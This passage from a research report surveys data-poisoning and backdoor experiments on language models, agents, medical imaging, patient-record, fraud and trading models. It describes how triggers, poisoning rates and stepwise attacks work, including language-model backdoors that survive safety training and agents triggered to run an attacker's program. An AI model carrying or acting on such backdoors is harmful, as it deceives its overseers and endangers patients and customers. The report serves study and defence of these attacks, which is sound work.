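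The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one model with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the trigger produced a harmful answer 96% of the time. The model refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93% of those with a phrase that looked similar to the trigger.

They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

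The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. In the 1,000-example version, cutting the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the model) to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later training on clean examples eventually reduced the success rate to almost zero. When they came at the end, 100 worked well but 20 did not, possibly because the earlier clean training had made the backdoor harder to learn.

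### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. They often continue with training on people's preferences between answers, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. An attacker who poisons web text needs the backdoor to survive all of this later training.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to respond to a trigger, in one case by inserting security flaws into code, and studied whether the behaviour survived further training. As Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, it could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training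 may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The behaviour was more likely to survive in larger models.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, objected that earlier work gave the attacker access after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data, which may be unrealistic. They instead poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens and then trained the models to be helpful and safe. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after this training, making the models produce gibberish, repeat confidential instructions from their prompts, or favour a chosen product or false fact. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the dataset, or about a million tokens, was poisoned.

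The attacks involving gibberish and confidential instructions used a trigger, but those that planted product preferences and false facts did not. Planting false medical claims, which the next section discusses, would not need a trigger either.

Souly and colleagues found that safety training could weaken a backdoor. They took poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German and trained them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly reduced the attack's success rate, and at least 100 brought it below 30%. Similar training reduced the success rate on Pythia almost to zero. The test favoured the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a hospital that does not know what a backdoor does cannot choose its training examples so well.

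In a later experiment, described in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) targeted agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. They poisoned the pretraining data so that a trigger would make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They then trained the models further using only clean data, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

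One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing Anthropic's name, which could occur in a user's own request. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the success rates after all three stages were:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
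| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, success rates of 92.7% and 10.5% would correspond to about 8% and 0.35% per attempt. The 32-attempt rates are not comparable with the single-attempt rates in most other experiments, although an attacker may need only one success.

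These results come from poisoned documents that described the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, such as in a technical manual. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent worked much less well. In the largest model, their success rates were 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the punctuation marks. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned way of responding but do not correct a false belief. Prose documents are also harder to filter. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that how attackers train a backdoor can affect whether it survives.

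With the poison reduced to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the punctuation trigger had a success rate of 1.4% in the largest model. These documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. An action that has to survive later training may therefore need many more documents. But this was a single run, and a poisoning rate 20 times as high gave a success rate of only 0.8%, so the difference between the two success rates is probably noise.

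Results differ on whether larger models retain more of the effects of poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that they did, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted preferences, such as for the vaccine maker Pfizer over Moderna. Pretraining with 0.1% of tokens poisoned made models of both 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters favour the attacker's choice about 19 percentage points more often. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger one. The results may differ because the planted preferences had no trigger. Clean fine-tuning can change how a model answers ordinary questions without activating a backdoor.

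Huang and colleagues tested what happens when somebody fine-tunes a model without knowing that it has a backdoor. They gave Qwen3-8B agents backdoors for actions such as transferring money, changing a bank password or deleting files, with triggers such as a city name or a language. Each backdoor worked almost every time. They then trained the agents to give a new response to a different trigger. In 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived fully or partly, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new response. This second round of training was unusual, so the figure may not apply to a bank that fine-tunes an agent on customer service conversations.

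### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A bank or hospital that adapts an outside model inherits any backdoor in it, and often cannot see the original training data. An outsider who poisons web text has to keep the poisoning rate low to avoid notice, but *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a malicious model maker can poison most or even all of the training data. Fine-tuning on clean records might weaken the backdoor, erase it or leave it intact, and the organisation cannot tell which has happened without knowing the trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests would not help much, since Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

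The organisation's own fine-tuning data is a separate risk, and it can be dangerous even if only a low percentage of the examples are poisoned. Suppose that 90 poisoned examples are enough and a hospital checks 500 randomly chosen examples by hand. The check would almost certainly include at least one poisoned example if the dataset had 5,000 examples, but would miss all 90 about 40% of the time if it had 50,000. The reviewer would also have to recognise any poisoned example in the sample.

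Testing each supplier's data separately could also miss a backdoor. Suppose a bank buys 5,000 sample conversations from a vendor, all with the same unusual greeting, and a model trained only on these behaves normally. If the bank then adds 100,000 similar conversations of its own without the greeting, a model trained on the mixture could learn to treat the greeting as a trigger, much as Qwen3-8B learned to react to the name Michael. The bank would need to test the model trained on the complete mixture, including with prompts that contain features found in only one supplier's data.

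## Experiments on medical data and models

Hospitals use language models to answer questions, image models to read scans, and smaller models to predict outcomes from patient records. Researchers have attacked all three kinds, using public datasets and their own models instead of a hospital's systems.

### False medical claims in web text

In a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested whether false medical claims in web text could make a language model dangerous. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the researchers work, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models, by inserting medical misinformation written by AI. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such an article in the invisible code of a web page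 shortly before a crawler was scheduled to visit.

Corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to significantly increase the risk of medical harm. In the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as their 250 poisoned documents contained. The attack needs no trigger, so the attacker never needs access to the hospital, and anyone who asks about the topic could get the false answer.

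The standard public tests of medical language models failed to detect the poisoned models. A likely reason is that the tests cover all of medicine. If the false claims affect ten questions in a test of 1,000, a model that gets all ten wrong loses only one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between models.

The researchers therefore built a check that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in nearly real time. If, for example, 1% of 100,000 answers were harmful and the check caught them at that rate but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, staff would have to review 9,900 harmless answers to find 919 harmful ones. The check could also flag a correct answer about a new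 treatment that nobody has added to the graph.

Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. Developers who filter web text more strictly, or rely more on medical journals, might get different results.

### Backdoors in chest X-rays

This report's running example, an X-ray model with a bright square as its trigger, closely resembles a real experiment. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. They added a small black square, the trigger, to 40% of the training images and labelled each of these as showing one chosen disease and no other.

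They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 60% in a patient who did not have it. They also repeated the count with a 90% threshold. To measure performance on clean images, they used the AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that always ranks images with a disease above images without it. The table shows the highest value of each measure during training, averaged over four networks:

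| Trigger | Success at 60% threshold | Success at 90% threshold | AUROC on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 57.4% | 26.8% | 0.846 |
| 1 pixel | 100% | 100% | 0.824 |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 100% | 100% | 0.824 |
| 3 × 3 pixels | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.851 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 100% | 99.7% | 0.850 |

These success rates overstate the effect of the trigger. The first row shows that, at some point in training, even the clean networks gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 60% in more than half of the relevant images. The rates also varied during training, and those reported are the highest values. With the three-by-three square and the 90% threshold, the lowest rate was 67.4%.

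The poisoning rate is a bigger obstacle for an attacker, because an archive in which 40% of the X-rays have the same single diagnosis would look wrong to anyone who counted the labels. The experiment shows that a medical image model can learn a tiny trigger without losing much accuracy. It does not show that someone with limited access could plant one.

Nwadike and colleagues also measured how often an attacker could use the backdoor before it affected the model's overall performance. The AUROC peaked at 0.847, about the same as for a clean network, when 1% of the test images carried the trigger, and fell to 0.761 when 10% did. The attackers they suggest, who could profit from a few false diagnoses at a time, include doctors and insurers whose payments depend on diagnoses, and companies that want approval for a drug or device. The researchers cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3–15%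 of the $3.3 trillion spent on US healthcare each year, or roughly $100 billion to $500 billion.

### Less visible triggers in medical images

*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024) describes two triggers for chest X-rays as alternatives to a black square, which can look out of place on a scan. One is a patch at the bottom centre of the image, where it blends in with the contour of the chest. The other spreads the trigger over the whole image by mixing in part of a second picture.

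*FIBA* (2021) introduced this second method for medical images. Any picture can be split mathematically into wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. The attacker changes the strength of some of these waves to match the trigger picture more closely, while the organs keep their shapes. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which proposes a detector for such attacks, *FIBA* tested the attack on three tasks: classifying skin lesions, outlining kidney tumours and finding flaws in endoscopy images. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with each of three other trigger pictures, including one of an animal and one of a person.

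The kidney experiment shows that a backdoor can affect a model's outline of one part of an image with little effect on another. Each outline's score is the area covered by both it and the correct outline, divided by the area covered by either. With a weak trigger, the tumour score fell from 55.6% on clean scans to 31.2% on triggered ones, while the kidney score fell only from 93.8% to 93.5%. A doctor who glanced at the result would see a well-outlined kidney. However, the model was not very good at outlining tumours even without the trigger, so a doctor might already know to check them.

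### Backdoors in shared add-ons for medical models

Hospitals with few labelled images can adapt a foundation model, a large pretrained model used as a base for many tasks. Some medical foundation models convert images and text into lists of numbers and compare these to find the description that best matches an image. To adapt such a model, a developer can put a short series of adjustable numbers, called a learned prompt, in front of each class name, such as "pneumonia", and train only the prompt.

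Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, studied how an attacker could put a backdoor into such a prompt. The attacker adjusts the prompt $p$ and a faint noise pattern $\delta$, the trigger, at the same time:

$$\min_{p,\,\delta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \mathcal{L}(f(x;p),\,y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta;p),\,\eta(y))$$

The first sum covers the clean images $D_c$ and keeps the model's predictions close to the correct labels $y$. The second covers the poisoned images $D_p$ and pushes the model's predictions towards the attacker's label $\eta(y)$. A limit on the size of each pixel change keeps the noise hard to see. The full method also adds a small patch, which this formula leaves out.

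An earlier version of the attack, from 2024, succeeded more than 90% of the time on several medical models while preserving accuracy on clean images. In these experiments, the attacker both poisons the data and trains the prompt. Khan and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a dishonest company that adapts models for hospitals, or someone who uploads prompts to a public repository.

They then tested whether a prompt made for one model still worked on another, using four foundation models and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue samples. The backdoors transferred, but how well depended on the dataset and on which model the prompt came from. A hospital therefore can't assume a suspicious prompt is harmless just because it was made for a different model, though the attack may fail.

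### Backdoors in patient records

Patient records are harder than images to alter without anyone noticing, because a reader knows which values are plausible. For example, a patient's height can't change within an hour the way their blood pressure can. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) designed a trigger that accounts for how quickly different values can change.

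They used the records of 21,139 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a hospital in Boston. Each record contained 17 measurements, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, for each of the first 48 hours. The models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. The trigger was a fixed set of small numbers that the attacker adds to a patient's measurements. To keep the changes plausible, the researchers limited the size of each measurement's 48-hour series of changes $t$:

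$$d(t) = \sqrt{t^\top C^{-1} t} \leq 2$$

The matrix $C$ describes how much the measurement normally varies and how closely its values at different hours move together. For a single value, $d$ is the change divided by the standard deviation. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10, adding 20 gives $d = 2$. A limit of 2 is much stricter for a whole series, since 48 independent random changes of ordinary size would give a $d$ of about 6.9. About 57% of the values in the records were missing, and the attacker left these gaps unchanged.

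With up to 5% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average across three kinds of model. On clean records, the poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones. The attack could make the models predict death for survivors or survival for patients who died. Since the trigger only requires adding fixed numbers, even a simple medical device could apply it.

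A later attack used the pattern of missing values in a patient's record as the trigger. Staff in intensive care often have no time to record every value, and developers usually fill a gap with the patient's previous value or a standard one. They may also give the model a mask, a table with a 1 for each measured value and a 0 for each value that the software filled in. The mask improves predictions, but an attacker can also manipulate it. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, erased some values and filled in others until the record had a chosen pattern of gaps, then reversed the label.

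A table of 48 hours by 17 measurements has 816 cells, so there are $2^{816}$ possible patterns. Most look nothing like a real patient's record, so the researchers trained a neural network on real patterns to generate similar ones. In 45% of the pairs with one real and one generated pattern, the two were more alike than the median pair of real patterns. The figure would have been 50% if the generated patterns had been indistinguishable from real ones by this measure.

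The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the simplest of four models with 0.4% of the training data poisoned. The 2021 method needed 3% to reach the same rate. In a dataset of 21,139 patients, 0.4% is about 85 records. A pattern of gaps is probably easier for a model to learn because it is identical in every poisoned record, while the small numbers used in the earlier trigger get mixed with each patient's own values.

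Clean performance hardly changed, except when an attack relabelled 5% of all records from deaths to survivals. Only 13.5% of the patients in the training data had died, so this attack removed more than a third of the recorded deaths. An attacker who targets a rare outcome may therefore have to poison fewer records to avoid reducing clean performance.

Joe and colleagues also tried to limit the attack to patients who weighed more than 80 kilograms. At first, the trigger affected lighter patients too. The attack became more selective when the researchers added records of lighter patients with the trigger and the correct label.

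A hospital can avoid this trigger by not giving the model the mask, although the model's predictions may become less accurate. The hospital could also compare the labels with its own records of deaths, which are much easier to check than a diagnosis of pneumonia. The attacker would need to edit up to two days of a patient's chart to activate the backdoor.

An attack through clinical notes is simpler because the trigger can be a short piece of text. *BadCLM* (2024) used meaningless letter pairs such as "mn" and "cf" to make language models mispredict deaths in hospital. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the experiment covered four clinical language models and again used MIMIC-III. But the attacker also changed the models' training by forcing some of their internal components to focus on the trigger, so someone who can only add notes would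 have less control.

### The argument that a few hundred examples are enough

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough to compromise a healthcare model. They argue that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset, so a large dataset offers no protection. They took their figures from 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and ran no attacks themselves. They give success rates of 60% to 95% for different kinds of model.

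Some of these figures have weaker support than the summary suggests. For X-ray and tissue image models, the analysis gives a success rate of 70–95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images, in datasets of up to a million. Its main source is *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues tested models on handwritten digits and traffic signs, not medical images. For models that learn from people's ratings, the analysis cites Rando and Tramèr for the claim that less than 1% of poisoned data is enough. Clarke and colleagues cite the same study but say it failed to plant a general backdoor with less than about 5%.

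The claim about absolute numbers comes mainly from Souly and colleagues, who studied language models. The better explanation for it is the one given earlier, that clean examples without the trigger barely weaken a backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues instead attribute it to repetition, since three to five passes through the training data turn 250 poisoned examples into 750 to 1,250 exposures. But clean examples are repeated just as often, so repetition alone can't explain why they would not dilute the poison.

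That explanation applies only to rare triggers. In the analysis's own radiology scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million, and the model starts to miss pneumonia in certain groups of patients. If membership of such a group is the trigger, many genuine images contain it too. Suppose the archive has 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia images from this group and the attacker adds 250 labelled "clear". In the linear model described earlier, the probability of "clear" for such images would settle at about 5% (250/5,250). The attacker would need far more poisoned images or an additional, rarer trigger.

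This scenario is one of eight that Abtahi and colleagues constructed, and they state that none describes a documented incident. They rate their confidence as medium in five scenarios and low in three. None has the direct support from studies relevant to healthcare that they require for a high rating.

In the most unusual scenario, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to pose as patients, visiting clinics over 12 to 18 months and describing scripted symptoms. Software records their stories in medical notes, and the hospital later trains other models on these notes. At $100 to $400 per person, the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000. The analysis gives this scenario a low confidence rating and notes that it has no precedent. In another scenario, an insider alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 historical transplant records to favour certain hospitals, and the bias takes three to five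 years to show up in survival statistics.

The estimated delays before detection, typically 6 to 12 months, are expert judgements. The reasoning behind them is plausible, because a missed cancer may take years to become apparent, but nobody has measured how long a hospital would take to discover a poisoned model.

### How clinical settings differ

Medical datasets are often small, which makes poisoned examples easier to find in a random check. In a dataset of 10,000 images, 250 poisoned ones make up 2.5%, compared with 0.025% in a dataset of a million. But the training data for a rare disease can be vulnerable in a dataset of any size. If a dataset has only 40 real images of a tumour, adding ten false ones makes them a fifth of the images with that label.

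Many hospitals also depend on the same suppliers. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that researchers tend to share pretrained clinical language models because training them is expensive. In the supplier scenario of Abtahi and colleagues, a single poisoned foundation model reaches 50 to 200 institutions. Each might see only a few odd errors and could not tell from its own cases that the others had the same problem.

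Privacy rules can make poisoned data harder to find. To detect coordinated fake patients, for example, a hospital would have to compare many people's visits, and to trace a poisoned image in a shared project, it might need another hospital's records. Abtahi and colleagues say that many institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records because they worry about breaking HIPAA in the US or the GDPR in Europe. They add that both laws allow such work for legitimate purposes, and they consider the difficulties practical hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers.

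Human review may be the most important safeguard, but its value depends on how a hospital uses the model. If a radiologist reads every X-ray before seeing the model's result, a false "clear" causes a disagreement and may do no harm. If the model decides which X-rays the radiologist reads first, a patient whose X-ray is falsely cleared waits longer. If nobody reads the X-rays that the model clears, the error goes uncaught. Disagreement is also a weak sign of an attack, since radiologists disagree in about 3–5% of cases, according to Abtahi and colleagues. In a hospital with 20,000 X-rays a year, ten attacks would be hidden among 600 to 1,000 ordinary disagreements.

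### Guidance from the health sector

Healthcare organisations have begun to prepare for poisoning. *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025) outlined forthcoming advice from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry group whose cybersecurity branch has more than 480 member organisations. A task group of 115 organisations had worked on AI since October 2024. The November 2025 preview lists data poisoning among the risks to AI-enabled medical devices and says the guidance will explain how to respond to poisoned models, including the use of secure backup copies. It also covers how to vet outside suppliers. In June 2026, the Health Sector Coordinating Council (2026) published a governance guide that also mentions data poisoning.

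These documents show that the sector takes the threat seriously enough to plan for it, but they aren't evidence that attacks have happened. The preview reports no incidents and gives no estimate of how common they are, and a list of risks can be based on laboratory results alone.

### What experiments in a hospital would have to test

None of the experiments above took place in a working hospital. The researchers put poisoned examples directly into a training dataset, so they did not test whether an employee could get false images or records past a hospital's checks and into the training data for the next version of a model. They added triggers to stored files, so they did not have to alter an image on its way from the scanner to the model or a chart that nurses were still updating.

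The imaging and patient record experiments also measured only the model's output, not whether a doctor would accept a false result, how long staff would take to become suspicious, or whether a patient would receive worse treatment.

Some attacks would be unethical to test on patients. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of organ transplants, where a test would mean deliberately giving organs to the wrong people. But a hospital could safely test the first step of an attack by submitting marked dummy images to a copy of its archive and training software, then deleting the resulting model. It could also show radiologists old X-rays with false model results and count how many of those results they correct.

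## Experiments on financial data and models

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on AI in finance and describes eight studies of data poisoning in detail. All eight are experiments, not incidents at banks, and only three used financial data. The other five used data such as photographs, artificial two-dimensional points and records of cloud services, but Zeng, Zhao and colleagues argue that the methods would carry over to finance.

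### Flipped labels in insurance fraud

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, trained a random forest to detect fraud in a dataset of one million insurance claims. After they flipped 5% of the labels at random, the share of frauds the model detected fell from 88% to 47%. False alarms rose from 0.5% to 2.8% of genuine claims, and accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. Zeng and colleagues cite the drop in detected fraud as proof that random flips can cause severe errors in finance.

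However, the figures don't fit together. If a share $f$ of the claims is fraudulent, accuracy before poisoning is

$$0.88f + 0.995(1-f) = 0.972$$

which gives $f = 20\%$. The same calculation after poisoning gives 45%, although flipping 5% of the labels could not change the share that much. The published precision (the share of flagged claims that are really fraudulent) implies only about 2% before poisoning and 3.5% after, so some of the results must be wrong.

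The damage Kure and colleagues report is surprisingly large. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, about 95% of the claims that look fraudulent still have the right label. Khan and Abusaqer's random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy with 20% of its labels flipped. Kure and colleagues also describe their attack once as flipping 5% of both kinds of label and once as flipping 5% of fraud labels only. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much flipped labels would harm an insurer.

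### A few labels in a rare class

Fraud models are vulnerable because they learn from very few frauds. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000,000 transactions, including 1,000 frauds, and an attacker relabels 100 of the frauds as genuine. This changes 0.01% of the data but 10% of the known frauds. If the model then misses 100 more frauds in the next million transactions, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, and even a model that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

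The effect depends on which labels the attacker flips. If the attacker picks the 100 at random, about 90% of each type of fraud is still labelled as fraud, and the model may hardly change. But if the bank has only 120 examples of one scam and the attacker relabels 100 of them, 17% are still labelled as fraud, and the model would probably learn to classify that scam as legitimate.

A bank can compensate for the rarity of fraud by giving each fraud more weight in training. With a weight of 999, the 20 remaining examples of the scam count as much as 19,980 genuine transactions and outweigh the 100 false labels. However, the same weighting magnifies the opposite error. If a shop has 5,000 genuine card payments and dishonest customers dispute ten of them as fraudulent, those ten count as 9,990 payments, against 4,990 with the correct label. A model with no other information would treat the shop's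 payments as probable fraud.

### Inverted default labels in credit scoring

Zeng and colleagues describe how an attacker could flip the labels that record whether selected past borrowers defaulted, so that a credit model approves risky loans or refuses good customers. They cite Patil and colleagues' 2024 study of credit scoring with federated learning, but don't report its results.

The first loan example shows why such a change could be hard to see. If an insider relabels the defaulters at 40% and 45% of income as "repaid", any cut-off between 45% and 50% matches all ten borrowers' labels, so the bank measures 100% accuracy on its own data, as it did before the attack. The bank could find the false labels by comparing them with its payment records, unless the insider can change those too. In a federated model, the other lenders could not make this comparison.

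An attacker might also poison a model gradually. In an experiment that Zeng and colleagues summarise, Zhan and colleagues added a few malicious examples before each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this could happen to credit models too. But the experiment used artificial data with two features, and a bank that retrains its credit model once a year would take 15 years to complete fifteen rounds.

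### Valid values as triggers

Banks mostly store customer data in tables, where a backdoor trigger can be a particular value in one field. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), also known as Tabdoor, gives the example of a loan applicant who manipulates a model's prediction of whether they can repay. The study tested several attacks on three transformers, a type of neural network also used in language models, with four standard datasets. Triggers within a field's normal range of values succeeded almost 100% of the time, even when very little of the training data was poisoned.

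An unusual value within the normal range can serve as a trigger and still pass a simple range check, which would reject an equally distinctive value outside the range, such as an age of 999. For example, suppose a loan form asks how many months the applicant has lived at their address, and the attacker chooses 217 as the trigger. The bank has 20 genuine records with this value, and half of those borrowers defaulted. The attacker adds 180 records of risky-looking borrowers with 217 months and the label "repaid". Now 190 of the 200 records with that value, or 95%, have the label "repaid". If the bank has about 100,000 records in total, the poisoning rate is only 0.18%.

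Whether the model can use this pattern depends on its design. A decision tree can isolate 217 by checking whether the number is above 216 and below 218. A linear model with a single weight for months cannot, because raising the score at 217 also raises it at 218 and above. For categories such as job titles, software often gives each title its own column, with a 1 for people who have that job and a 0 for everyone else. Even a linear model can then learn a rare job title as a trigger, just as the linear X-ray model learned the bright square.

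The attacker can reduce accidental activations by combining fields. If one applicant in 500 has lived at their address for 217 months, a bank with 100,000 applications a year would see the trigger about 200 times by chance. If the trigger also requires three children, and one applicant in 50 has three, the number falls to about four, assuming the two are unrelated. But grouping the months into bands before training would erase this trigger, just as rounding to whole dollars erases the 37 cents in the earlier example.

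As in the first loan example, an outsider would struggle to create the poisoned records because the bank would reject applicants who look risky. Applicants who look safe and repay would add little to the trigger's weight. The attack is therefore more plausible for an employee or a data supplier.

*CatBack* (2025), a later paper on backdoors in tabular data, also describes an attacker who alters the data-loading software to add the trigger to some training records as it loads them. The stored records remain clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack.

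### Bank transfers that retrain a fraud detector

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, studied an attacker who cannot edit the bank's data or choose labels. The attacker instead gets false labels by fooling the bank's fraud detector, as follows:

1. The attacker uses malware to observe customers' past transfers and send money from their accounts.
2. The attacker trains a substitute detector on other banking data.
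3. The attacker designs transfers that resemble each victim's usual amounts and times. If the substitute flags one, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again.
4. The attacker submits the transfers that pass. If the bank's detector also accepts them, the bank records them as legitimate.
5. The bank retrains its detector on these records, and the attacker tries larger amounts.

The researchers simulated two months of attacks on 30 randomly chosen customers, using about 471,000 real transfers from an Italian bank. Most of the frauds in the training data were artificial because the bank had supplied few real ones. The table shows average results from three runs with a greedy attacker, who takes large amounts early. The bank retrained its detector every two weeks. "Protected" victims are those whose accounts the bank froze after it detected a fraud.

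| Detector | Stolen with no knowledge of the detector | Victims protected | Stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | 84% | €279,612 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | €347,093 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | €871,092 |
| XGBoost (combined decision trees) | €264,530 | 71% | €468,046 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% | €1,029,231 |

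An attacker with full knowledge was never caught, but Paladini and colleagues consider that case hardly achievable. When the attacker knew nothing about the detector, their own substitute detector rejected about nine in ten planned transfers, and the bank's detector accepted 49–83% of the rest. Without this knowledge, the greedy attacker got only about 55 to 113 fraudulent transfers into the bank's data on average, or 0.01–0.02% of all transactions.

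The detectors also gave recent transfers more weight, because customers' habits change. Each transfer's weight was $e^{-t/k}$, where $t$ is its age and $k$ is half a year. A transfer from last week counted about 2.6 times as much as one from six months ago, which helps an attacker whose false records are all new.

It is unclear how much of the theft resulted from poisoning, because the study did not test a detector that never retrained, and many of the frauds would have succeeded against one. If retraining were the main cause, weekly retraining should probably have helped the attacker more than retraining every two weeks. The researchers found no substantial difference overall, although a fully informed attacker stole nearly twice as much from the neural network when it retrained weekly.

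Zeng and colleagues cite this study as evidence about both fraud detection and anti-money-laundering systems, but it tested only fraud detection. Its closest link to money laundering is the active learning detector, which is partly based on a system for finding laundering. A similar attack on a laundering model might last longer, because no customer would lose money and complain. Their survey also suggests, based on an experiment with images and text, that poisoning could disrupt models that group suspicious accounts together.

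### Trading models

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, poisoned a neural network that took 30 days of Google's share price as input and recommended buying or selling based on a prediction for two weeks later. They first trained a clean model and calculated how much money it would make or lose on each 30-day period in the training data. They then swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels of the least profitable 10% of periods and trained a new model.

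In simulated trading on later prices, the clean model made $2,748 and the poisoned one lost $915. Accuracy fell only slightly because it counts every wrong recommendation equally, but a few large losses can exceed the profit from many good trades. A trading firm that monitored only accuracy could miss the attack.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison used only one clean model and one poisoned model. The prediction loss was 2.65 for the clean model and 5.8 for the poisoned one, but another clean model in the same study had a loss of 4.95. Gallagher and colleagues attribute the difference between the two clean models to their random starting weights. Chance could therefore also explain part of the gap between the clean and poisoned models.

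The attack also requires access to the firm's training data and a copy of its model, which the researchers think a malicious employee or a hacker could get. However, the labels in this case depend only on later share prices, so the firm could recalculate them from public data and find the swapped ones.

### Changing a record without changing the model

Many attacks on financial AI do not change the training data. Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, studied companies that alter their own accounts to deceive fraud detection models. In about half of cases, a company could inflate its earnings by 100–200% and still lower its fraud score by 15%. This is evasion, because the model is unchanged and treats every other company as before. It would become poisoning if someone deliberately got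 the false accounts into the training data, labelled as honest, to change how the model judges later accounts.

The distinction between poisoning training data and altering a finished model's inputs also applies to share prices. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, altered the prices given to a finished forecasting model to change the trend it predicts. Researchers sometimes call this poisoning too. The survey by Zeng and colleagues includes *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (2016) among its eight studies, but it describes an attacker who changes recent prices fed to a fixed model. Each forecast becomes an input for the next one, so a small change can spread through the whole forecast without altering the model's parameters.

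Zeng and colleagues also say that polluted data could make a trading model place bad trades, citing *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*. Later in the survey, they list the same study among attacks on models already in use.

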